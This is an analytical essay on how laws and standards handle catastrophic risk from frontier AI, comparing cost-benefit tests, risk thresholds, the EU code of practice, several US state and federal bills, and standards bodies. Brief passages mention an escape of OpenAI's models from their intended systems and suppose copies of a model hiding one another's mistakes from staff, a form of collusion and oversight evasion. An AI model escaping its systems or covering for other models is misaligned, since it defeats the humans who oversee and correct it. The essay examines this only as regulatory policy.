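Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses across everyone affected. The usual justification is that if the total gain exceeds the total loss, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. That compensation might be impossible after a catastrophe, since the developer could be bankrupt and nobody can compensate the dead. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks but held developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. A developer that keeps much of the profit and bears little of the harm will take more risk than the public would want.

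The problem is smaller when nearly everyone shares the benefits and the risk. Suppose 100 million Americans each gain $20 a year from the earlier model, or $2 billion in total. Its $20 million expected loss, spread evenly over the whole population, is about six cents a person. Most people who don't use this model probably use another product that puts them at some small risk and benefits them more. This reply fails if the danger falls mainly on one group, such as people who live near chemical plants or in countries where the model is not on sale. An assessor can't tell this from the total net gain, and so would have to report separately who gains and who is at risk.

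Some critics reject pricing lives and health. Glicksman (2011) pointed out in testimony to Congress, *Raising the Agency's Grades*, that the EPA then valued a life at $9.1 million and the Department of Transportation at about $6 million. The EPA also priced an asthma patient's emergency visit at $363, and until shortly before that agencies had given no value to preventing catastrophic climate change. Glicksman thought agencies should consider costs and benefits, but only as one factor among several, because the figures look more exact than they are and leave out harms that are hard to price.

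The omissions are a serious problem for catastrophes, which may destroy institutions as well as lives. The dollar value assigned to a life matters less than the estimated chance of an outbreak. The Department of Transportation's figure for a life has roughly doubled since Glicksman testified, partly through inflation, whereas forecasts of an outbreak differ 200-fold. Refusing to set a value does not avoid the trade-off between money and lives. The $5 million safeguard prevents $10 million of expected loss, or 0.73 expected deaths, so a developer that rejects it as too expensive has implicitly decided that preventing a death is not worth $6.8 million.

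### Weighing a model and weighing a regulation

People use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to allow a product and, separately, whether to adopt a rule about it. A product and a rule restricting it can both pass. If the earlier model is worth $2 billion a year, it passes without the $5 million safeguard, but a regulation requiring the safeguard also passes, and one banning the model fails. So a developer cannot argue that its model needs no regulation because its benefits exceed its risks.

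Missing evidence can favour the developer, whether an assessor is weighing a model or an agency is weighing a regulation. If nobody can quantify a danger, the assessor may count it as zero, and the agency may count the benefit of preventing it as zero. A law can counteract this by making the developer show that its model is safe enough.

US agencies mostly use cost-benefit analysis on regulations. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, explains that they analyse a rule after deciding to propose it, and a White House office then reviews their work. Nobody routinely analyses a decision to leave a danger alone. The system can therefore stop wasteful rules but seldom prompts worthwhile ones. This is a particular weakness for catastrophes, which governments are more likely to worsen by inaction than by action. Livermore proposes that the White House office look for catastrophic risks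 that agencies are neglecting and for measures against them that would pass a cost-benefit test.

There may be many such measures. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, assess a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They reason as follows:

1. The programme would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.
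2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the programme would save an expected 181,500 of 330 million Americans.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it by 7 per cent a year, it is still worth $646 billion.

The programme would break even if it reduced the risk by only 0.06 percentage points. The first step, the 0.1-point reduction, is the weakest because Shulman and Thornley illustrate it with a thought experiment and cannot show it from data. Their figures for pandemics are more solid, because pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century and the argument does not depend on forecasting something unprecedented. Since COVID-19 cost $16 trillion, the United States could justify spending up to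 $32 billion a year to cut the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points.

Shulman and Thornley offer a good reply to the complaint that cost-benefit analysis neglects catastrophes. When analysts include low-probability disasters, the method can justify much more protection than governments now pay for. But Shulman and Thornley ask whether particular protective measures are worth their cost. Their argument supports a duty to adopt worthwhile safeguards, but not a test that lets a developer skip them because its model is valuable.

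### A numerical limit on risk

Three other approaches give cost a smaller role. To compare them, suppose the earlier model's developer could add three safeguards in turn, each halving the remaining chance of disaster.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Expected loss prevented | Yearly chance of disaster afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $5 million | $10 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Second | $6 million | $5 million | 1 in 4,000 |
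| Third | $30 million | $2.5 million | 1 in 8,000 |

Under the Hand formula, the developer needs only the first.

A risk threshold is a fixed limit on the likelihood of a given harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give examples from other industries in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

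A limit on each person's risk, like the benchmarks in chemicals law, would hardly constrain the earlier model, but a limit on the chance of the disaster itself would. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that the risk of an accident with 50 or more deaths at a major industrial site is intolerable if its yearly chance exceeds 1 in 5,000. The earlier model starts at 1 in 1,000 and meets that limit only after the third safeguard. The developer would have to either spend $30 million to prevent $2.5 million of expected loss or withhold the model.

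Koessler and colleagues argue that thresholds stop companies from waiting until they have seen the results to decide how much risk is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to estimate its risk as low. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which developers can test more reliably. For example, a developer might work out that a model able to guide a novice through every step of making a nerve agent would exceed the 1-in-5,000 limit, and then test for that ability.

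Companies have mostly skipped the first step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that current thresholds are largely qualitative, and that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's framework defined dangerous capabilities but never stated how much risk the company would accept.

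Somebody still has to choose the number and decide whether it covers one model or all of them. If 20 models each carry an independent 1-in-5,000 yearly risk of disaster, the combined risk is about 1 in 250 a year. Some developers avoid an absolute limit by comparing a new model's risk with that of an older or rival model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can let risk rise unnoticed. If each release may be 10 per cent riskier than the last, a model ten releases later could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

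### The British duty to do what is reasonably practicable

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), concerned a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The employer must prove the disproportion.

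For the earlier model, this duty clearly requires the first safeguard and probably the second, because a cost 1.2 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. The third costs 12 times its benefit, so the developer could probably leave it out. But British regulators also expect companies to keep risk below the tolerable limit, and if the 1-in-5,000 figure applied, the developer would need the third safeguard whatever it cost.

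The requirement of gross disproportion gives some protection against bad estimates. Under the Hand formula, the first safeguard is worth its cost only if the yearly chance of disaster is at least 1 in 2,000. If a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at ten times the benefit, the duty requires the safeguard even if the chance is as low as 1 in 20,000. A developer that underestimated a 1 in 2,000 risk tenfold would still have to install it.

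The law does not fix the ratio. During the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, officials suggested a factor of about two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. Asquith described the sacrifice as the employer's, so it is also unclear how to count burdens on other people, such as vaccine researchers whose questions a filter blocks. The duty is untested on AI models, and a court might doubt that it covers harm done by strangers who use a model after its release.

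### The EU code's acceptance criteria

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A voluntary code of practice offers them one way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

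Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though it may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. It must also set criteria for whether the risk is acceptable. These normally consist of tiers of model capability, which must be measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model before continuing, and restrict or withdraw it if necessary. It must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

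For the earlier model, the developer might define a tier at which a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If the model reached that tier, the developer would have to show that its safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. The criteria need not mention benefits, so a model worth $2 billion a year would not automatically get more leeway than one worth $8 million. But the code does not forbid developers from considering benefits, and Ziosi and colleagues note that Meta and Anthropic refer to benefits in their frameworks.

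Like SB 53, the code lets the developer choose the acceptable level of risk, but it requires the developer to justify that level and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for flawed tests, later improvements in the model and users who get round the safeguards, but the code does not specify its size. If the developer adopts the British limit of 1 in 5,000 and installs all three safeguards, which bring its best estimate down to 1 in 8,000, the margin is a factor of 1.6. That is very small compared with the 200-fold spread among forecasters. With a tenfold margin, the estimate would have to be 1 in 50,000 or lower, and the developer would need about three more safeguards as effective as the first three before it could release the model.

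## What AI laws ask developers to do with recommended practice

The EU code is one of several documents that advise developers on catastrophic risk. American laws and bills on frontier models refer to such recommended practice, but none of the main ones simply requires developers to follow it. The table compares the relevant clauses in five texts: the California Legislature's enrolled SB 1047; SB 53 as codified in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*; the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*; SB 315 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed version that preceded the final text; and the US House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act.

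| Text | What the developer must do | Which practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | "Consider" it | Industry best practices, and applicable guidance from named government bodies and "other reputable standard-setting organizations" |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework describing how it "approaches" incorporating it | "National standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" |
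| RAISE Act as amended | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" incorporating it | As SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish information on how it "carries out" incorporating it | "Widely-accepted" national, international and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks and methods |

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois's framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028.

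### Considering, describing and complying

Suppose NIST, the US government's standards agency, recommends that outside virologists test every frontier model before release, but a developer decides to use only its own staff.

SB 1047 would have required the developer to consider the recommendation, which means reading it and weighing it seriously, but the developer could then have rejected it. A short memo explaining why its own virologists were good enough would probably have satisfied the clause. A developer that never read the recommendation would have violated the clause, even if its own tests were better than NIST's.

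Ignoring the clause would have been risky. An auditor would have checked every year whether the developer met its duties, including this one, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed an annual statement of compliance.

Under SB 53, the same developer might write that it "reviews NIST guidance each year and adopts what suits its models". That is probably enough, because it describes an approach. It is less likely to be enough in New York, where the developer must explain in detail how it handles the matter. The developer would presumably have to name the NIST document and explain what it does about outside testing.

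The FRONTIER Act's wording implies that the developer incorporates some recommended practice. A developer that incorporated none would have nothing to describe and would probably break the law. But the bill does not require developers to adopt every recommendation, so a developer could still choose not to use the outside virologists.

A duty to comply would leave no such choice. The developer would have to hire the virologists or break the law.

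### Whether SB 53 requires any incorporation

A developer in California might go further and announce that it incorporates no outside standards. A state lawyer could object that a developer can't describe how it approaches incorporating standards unless it incorporates some. The lawyer could add that the legislature knew how to make something optional, because elsewhere in the same section it wrote that a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practices in the reports it publishes with each new model.

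The developer has the better argument. The same list requires it to describe how it approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risk. California's legislators considered making outside evaluation mandatory and dropped the idea, so they evidently did not think this wording required it. The clause on standards is worded the same way, so it should have the same effect. A developer that uses no outside standards would therefore probably comply with SB 53, though it would have to disclose on its website that it uses none.

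### How recommended practice can become binding

A developer can make voluntary advice binding on itself by promising in its framework to follow it, because SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework promises to follow NIST's advice on hiring outside virologists, for example, failing to hire them is a violation. A false claim to follow the advice could be a separate violation, unless the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

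The fine may be too small to make the developer keep an expensive promise. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts California's maximum fine at $1 million per violation. If the outside tests cost $5 million a year, breaking the promise once would be cheaper than keeping it. The FRONTIER Act has the same maximum but treats each day as a separate violation, so the fines could exceed the cost of the tests within a week.

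New York and Illinois also let developers substitute federal rules for some state duties. New York's new AI office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting requirements at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document meets its state reporting duty by doing so, and breaks state law if it fails to. Voluntary federal guidance would therefore become binding under New York law for any developer that chose to use it.

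The Illinois provision is broader because following a designated document would count as compliance with the whole act. To qualify, the document must also require independent audits and address catastrophic risk in a way substantially equivalent to the state's. Few guidance documents are likely to meet those conditions.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and would review the requirements every year. The requirements could make parts of recommended practice mandatory, such as using outside virologists. Developers' frameworks would be due one year after enactment, so companies would have about six months to adapt if the requirements came out on time.

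Auditors have less freedom than developers. In Illinois, they must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Financial auditors have detailed standards of this kind, developed over decades. Auditors of frontier models will have to borrow from these, but financial standards don't help them judge whether a test for weapons knowledge was any good. The Illinois audit covers compliance with the act, so an auditor can report that a developer failed to describe its use of standards, but has no clear basis for objecting that the developer chose weak ones.

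### The bodies and their documents

Five groups have written most of the recommended practice that a frontier developer would consult:

| Body | Who runs it | Main documents | Attention to catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Department of Commerce | AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a supplement on generative AI (2024), and drafts on the misuse of powerful models (2024 and 2025) | Direct in the misuse drafts, otherwise limited |
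| ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | National standards bodies | ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI (2023) and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management (2023) | Little |
| CEN and CENELEC | European national standards bodies | Draft standards for the "high-risk" systems in the EU's AI Act, such as hiring software | Little |
| Drafters of the EU code of practice | Independent experts appointed by the EU's AI Office | Code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) | Direct |
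| Frontier Model Forum | AI companies | Reports on risk thresholds, dangerous-capability tests and safeguards | Direct |

NIST's framework sorts risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It suits almost any organisation that uses AI, such as a bank or a hospital, and lets each one decide how much risk to accept. The drafts on misuse are closer to the subject of frontier laws. They advise developers to predict how a model could help someone cause serious harm, measure that ability, and release the model only if the risk is manageable.

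ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's management system, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets these requirements. The standard does not limit how dangerous a model may be, so a certified company could release a very dangerous one after following every required procedure.

The European standards bodies have concentrated on systems used for sensitive purposes rather than on the general-purpose models behind them. Until they produce a standard for those models, the AI Act lets developers rely on the code of practice.

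ISO, CEN and CENELEC have the most formal procedures for reaching agreement, but their documents deal least with catastrophes. The documents that directly address catastrophes come from a government agency, a panel of appointed experts and the industry itself. A developer can therefore cite a respected international standard to appear responsible without addressing the risks that SB 53 covers. Readers of its framework should check what each cited document is about.

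The bodies that issue guidance can also change. SB 1047 named the US AI Safety Institute as a source of guidance in 2024, and the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025. A court would probably have treated CAISI as the institute's successor, but naming a new office in a statute is still risky.

The federal government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models is another possible source of guidance. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had finalised the framework in August but not released it to the public. A developer that has seen the framework could follow it, but people without access to it could not check whether the developer had done so.

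### The White House accord's internal standards

Six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The September accord contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

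- By 31 December, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
- By the same date, it will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

The controls are meant to monitor whether models behave as their developers intend (their alignment) and to ensure that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The escape of OpenAI's models in July was a failure of this kind.

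What the White House calls "minimum internal standards for internal controls" are due in January. Each company sets its own, so there may be six different sets, and the published commitments do not specify how strict they must be. Two companies could both truthfully report having minimum standards even if one required a person to approve every connection its agents make to an outside system and the other only recorded the connections and reviewed a sample each month.

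Stan points out that the accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. But a company could copy its internal standards into its SB 53 framework, and California could then fine it for breaking them. That gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to keep the standards out of the framework.

If the six sets of standards turned out to be similar, the parts they shared could become the first real industry practice on keeping models inside their intended systems. Outsiders could confirm the similarity only if the companies published their standards.

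### How developers answer under SB 53

Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI models and loss of control. Anthropic had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. A developer can cite such a certificate to show that it uses an international standard, and the claim is easy to check. The certificate is good evidence that the company has an orderly process for managing AI, but weak evidence that its test for a particular weapon works.

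A more useful answer to the SB 53 requirement would connect each document to a decision. Compare two answers that a developer might publish:

- "Our framework is informed by NIST, ISO and Frontier Model Forum publications."
- "We follow NIST's draft advice on predicting misuse. We do not follow its advice on outside virologists, because our own team has scored higher on the same tests. Our chief safety officer reviews this decision every six months."

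Both probably satisfy California's law. The second is much more informative, because an outsider can disagree with the reason for rejecting the advice and later check whether the review took place. It also carries more legal risk, as any precise promise in a framework does. Large developers will probably publish one framework for the whole country, so New York's requirement for detail may determine how much detail they give in California too.

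### Who decides what counts

In SB 1047, "reputable" describes the organisation, so any applicable guidance from NIST would have counted, even a draft that no company had adopted. In the FRONTIER Act, "widely-accepted" describes the practice, so a new NIST draft might not qualify at first, while a method that every large developer used would, whoever had invented it.

"Industry-consensus" in the state laws could mean two things. Standards bodies use "consensus" to mean general agreement, reached through a formal process, without sustained opposition from any important group. Hardly any practice specific to frontier models meets that definition. The phrase could also mean whatever most of the industry does. This second meaning fits better because the laws list national and international standards separately. It would include at least some of the Frontier Model Forum's advice.

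New York's legislature has itself identified one industry best practice, which is to create, use and publish safety frameworks. The findings in its amending law state that the major developers have already made this best practice, but that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. Developers therefore seem to agree more on having a framework than on what to put in it.

Agreement is hard to measure among so few companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU code in 2025, and Meta refused. A regulator could call the code widely accepted because most of the leading American developers signed it. Meta could reply that the others signed because the code was a convenient way to satisfy European law, which does not show that they thought it was the best way to prevent a disaster. Membership in industry groups is no clearer a measure. Microsoft helped found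 the Frontier Model Forum and Amazon later joined it, but neither is among the six companies in the White House accord.

A definition based on what companies do also lets the regulated companies set their own standard. If five developers all stop using outside virologists, outside testing is no longer industry practice, although the danger has not changed.

The laws give the decision to different people:

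- **SB 53.** The developer decides first, and a court could review its choice if the attorney general sued.
- **RAISE Act.** The state's new AI office can make rules to implement the law, so it could probably clarify which documents count.
- **FRONTIER Act.** The Under Secretary could do so through the minimum requirements for frameworks.
- **SB 1047.** A court would have decided, with help from yearly state guidance that had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the AI Safety Institute.

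Under SB 1047, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the state guidance. It would have included people from the AI industry and the open-source community, and experts on weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. No member, including the one from industry, could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated, such as shares in a frontier developer. This rule would have protected the board's independence but excluded many of the people who knew most about the largest models.

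Another California bill, SB 813, proposed a state commission to write standards for AI auditors. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the commission would publish minimum standards, based on existing legal requirements, and advanced standards, reflecting emerging best practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also argued that federal agencies should formally set standards.

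An official list of documents would be better than leaving each developer to decide what counts as recommended practice. Developers would know what to read, and outsiders could compare their responses to the same documents. The list would need frequent revision, since tests recommended for last year's models may not detect what newer models can do. The FRONTIER Act's yearly review would help if the Under Secretary had enough expert staff to do it properly.

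### When no document covers the risk

Suppose a developer discovers that copies of its model, working on separate projects inside the company, have begun to hide one another's mistakes from the staff. No government agency, standards body or industry group has published advice about this.

SB 1047 would have required the most of developers. Even with no guidance to consider, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including by taking "other appropriate measures" beyond the specific steps in the bill. Its annual statement would also have had to assess the risk that following its own safety protocol would not be enough. The developer therefore could not have defended itself merely by pointing out that no standard existed.

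SB 53 requires the developer to explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the developer assesses the new behaviour as a catastrophic risk, it must also send the state a summary, normally within three months. It does not have to adopt any particular safeguard unless it has committed to one in its own framework. It could truthfully write that no published standard addresses the problem, and add nothing more.

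Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would also have to satisfy an independent verification organisation (IVO), whose assessment covers internal use. Because published methods can fall behind, the bill requires an applicant for an IVO licence to explain how it will keep its methods up to date. An IVO can lose its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. It would therefore have to devise a way to assess the hidden mistakes. Smaller developers would not need an IVO, so they would not face this assessment.

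## Why standard-setting bodies contradict one another

A developer has no published advice on some risks, but it may have several documents on better-known ones that seem to disagree. The disagreement is often less serious than it looks, because the developer can usually follow all the advice at once, though sometimes at extra cost.

### Four kinds of conflict

Two recommendations contradict each other in the strict sense if no developer could follow both. Suppose one body advises developers to keep their test records for at least five years, and another advises at least two. A developer that keeps them for five years follows both. If the second body instead advises deleting the records within two years, no developer could follow both.

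| Kind of conflict | Example | Can a developer follow both? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction | Keep records for at least five years; delete them within two | No |
| Double cost | Two bodies each want their own test for the same danger | Yes, by paying for both tests |
| Different definitions | One body counts a model's escape as a serious incident even if it hurts nobody; the other does not | Yes, by keeping track of both meanings |
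| Superseded advice | A new edition of a standard changes the recommended test | Usually only the new edition matters |

Most safety advice sets minimums, and two minimums never contradict each other. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. Two documents contradict each other only when one demands what the other forbids. Prohibitions and maximums usually come from people who are protecting something other than safety, such as privacy or trade secrets, so contradictions are most likely where their advice and safety advice cover the same activity.

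King similarly distinguishes state laws that require duplicate reports from those with contradictory requirements. He warns that contradictory laws could force a company to make separate products for different states or to leave a state. Separate products would let the company comply with contradictory laws in two states, but it would have to pay for two products.

Superseded advice causes trouble when other documents still refer to it. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the second edition of the general guidelines in ISO 31000, replaced the 2009 edition. Under the usual drafting convention, a dated reference to a standard means that edition only, while an undated reference means the latest one. A developer that promised in its SB 53 framework to follow a dated edition might therefore have to keep following it after a newer edition replaces it, until the developer amends the framework.

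### Risk to an organisation and risk to other people

The best-documented disagreement is over the word "risk". ISO (2018) defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A note to the definition, reproduced in the EU railway agency's glossary entry *Risk* (ERA), adds that the effect can be positive, negative or both. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*).

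The two definitions can lead to different decisions. Suppose the developer of the earlier model, which has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of disaster, could lose at most $3 billion. If the developer's only objective is to protect its money, the risk to that objective is an expected loss of $3 million a year, compared with $20 million for everyone. The $5 million safeguard would save the developer only $1.5 million, so the developer would reject it.

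ISO's definition of risk also covers matters that the AI Act's does not. The possibility that the model will sell twice as well as expected is a risk under ISO 31000, because it is an uncertain effect on the company's objectives, but it is not a risk under the AI Act, because it involves no harm.

The two approaches largely agree if a company makes it an objective not to hurt anyone. The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives" and meet its obligations to interested parties (ISO/IEC, 2023). It also calls for organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society. The ISO documents still leave each company a good deal of freedom to decide how much other people's losses count.

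That freedom was a problem for EU law, which exists to protect the public. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Commission's scientists, found that international standards tended to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. It concluded that standards for the AI Act should concentrate on health, safety and fundamental rights, and on the product rather than the organisation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, ISO/IEC 42001's "goals and definitions are not aligned" with the quality management system that the act requires, so the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write a new standard.

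Much of the difference comes from the groups' mandates. ISO and IEC write standards for any organisation in the world that chooses to use them, while CEN and CENELEC were carrying out a request under a particular law.

The new standard is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first to support the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a decision in the EU's Official Journal. That publication gives the standard limited legal force, because authorities must now presume that a company following it meets the matching requirements of the act unless they can prove otherwise.

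An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), a catalogue entry from Slovenia's standards body, shows that ISO/IEC 42001 has become a European standard. But the presumption applies only after the Commission assesses a standard against the act and cites it in the Official Journal, and the Commission had already found that ISO/IEC 42001 had the wrong goals.

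A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 does not have to start again to meet EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of EN 18286, let companies add its requirements to an existing management system and included an annex matching its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. The conflict is therefore over definitions, though meeting both standards adds some cost. It affects only providers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, so a frontier model developer needs EN 18286 only if it also sells such a system.

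ISO 31000 and CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) seem to contradict each other because they serve different purposes. The stated subject of ISO 31000 is "managing risk faced by organizations", while the European draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". A company can use ISO 31000 for risks to its business and the European standard, once it is final, for the dangers its product poses to other people.

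### How the US AI Safety Institute changed its mission

A single body can also change its advice. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, to develop tests and guidance for the safety of advanced models. It produced the drafts on misuse. The institute was less than a year old when California's legislature passed SB 1047, which named it as a source of guidance.

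In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission. CAISI became the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, with instructions to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also took on the new task of defending American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. CSIS treats the change as part of a wider move away from the language of safety and points out that Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.

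CAISI's work on catastrophic risk changed less than its name did. CSIS reports that in 2026 CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. King notes that CAISI is developing ways to measure advanced models and compare American models with foreign ones, but has no power to regulate.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, among other topics, from its AI Risk Management Framework. The EU code of practice, by contrast, treats large-scale harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. A developer that relied only on the newer American priorities could miss a danger that the EU code requires it to assess. It can avoid this by following both, because American guidance does not forbid studying manipulation.

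The new mission did not by itself cancel the old documents. Unless NIST withdraws the misuse drafts, a developer may find two sets of advice from the same office, written under administrations with different priorities. It is too early to call the older set superseded, but a developer could reasonably give it less weight.

If SB 1047 had become law, the change in Washington would have affected California too, because the bill tied the state's yearly guidance to the institute's. Without a vote in California, a new commerce secretary could have changed what developers there had to consider.

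### Different members

The CEN-CENELEC draft on risk lists national standards bodies from 34 countries as members, including those of Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, which are outside the EU. ISO has members worldwide, while the Frontier Model Forum consists of AI companies. These groups will not all agree about safeguards that are costly for companies and useful to consumers.

EN 18286 had an unusually broad group of contributors. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, worked on it from the beginning and argued for stronger consumer protection, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The draft included an annex on consulting the people an AI system affects about their fundamental rights. A committee of only AI companies would have had less reason to include that annex.

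Standard-setting bodies also need members with unfamiliar expertise to cover subjects such as discrimination. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that this type of European standard had never before been used to show that a product respected fundamental rights. Engineers who know how to test household appliances may have no particular knowledge of discrimination law.

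Uneven participation has still caused concern. In its formal request, the Commission told the standards bodies to help small companies and civil society take part alongside large firms. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a separate effort to involve more groups. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about how inclusive and transparent the process was. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more transparency in November 2026.

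It is plausible that membership shapes standards, but the evidence here is indirect. It is hard to prove that a particular member changed a particular clause, partly because outsiders see little of the discussion.

### Different evidence

Two bodies can answer the same question differently because they have read different studies. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, a common weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic to humans. Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. The cancer agency relied on publicly available studies and considered commercial mixtures as well as glyphosate itself. The food authority also used manufacturers' unpublished studies and assessed the pure chemical.

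Guidance on frontier models could easily conflict in a similar way. CAISI can test some models before release, while a standards committee usually has to rely on published research. If confidential tests showed that a filter failed against skilled attackers, CAISI might advise developers not to rely on it while the committee still recommended it. CAISI might then be unable to explain its advice without revealing how to beat the filter.

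### Different speed

The Commission formally requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, and the first one appeared in July 2026. The Joint Research Centre reported that committees had struggled to agree on what new documents to write and what they should cover. The draft on risk management went out for comment only in May 2026.

The European Union changed the law partly because the standards were late. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation postponed the duties on high-risk systems and took effect on 27 July, six days before many of those duties would have begun.

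The EU code of practice took less than a year to write because appointed experts could finish it without a formal agreement among dozens of national bodies. But a standard that many countries and industries accept is less likely to contain an eccentric requirement. A developer may therefore have to choose between a recent document with little support and a widely supported one based on older models.

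### Commercial and national interests

The owner of a method can make money when a standard recommends it. CEN and CENELEC ask readers of their drafts to report any relevant patents, because everyone who follows a standard may need a licence for a patented method in it.

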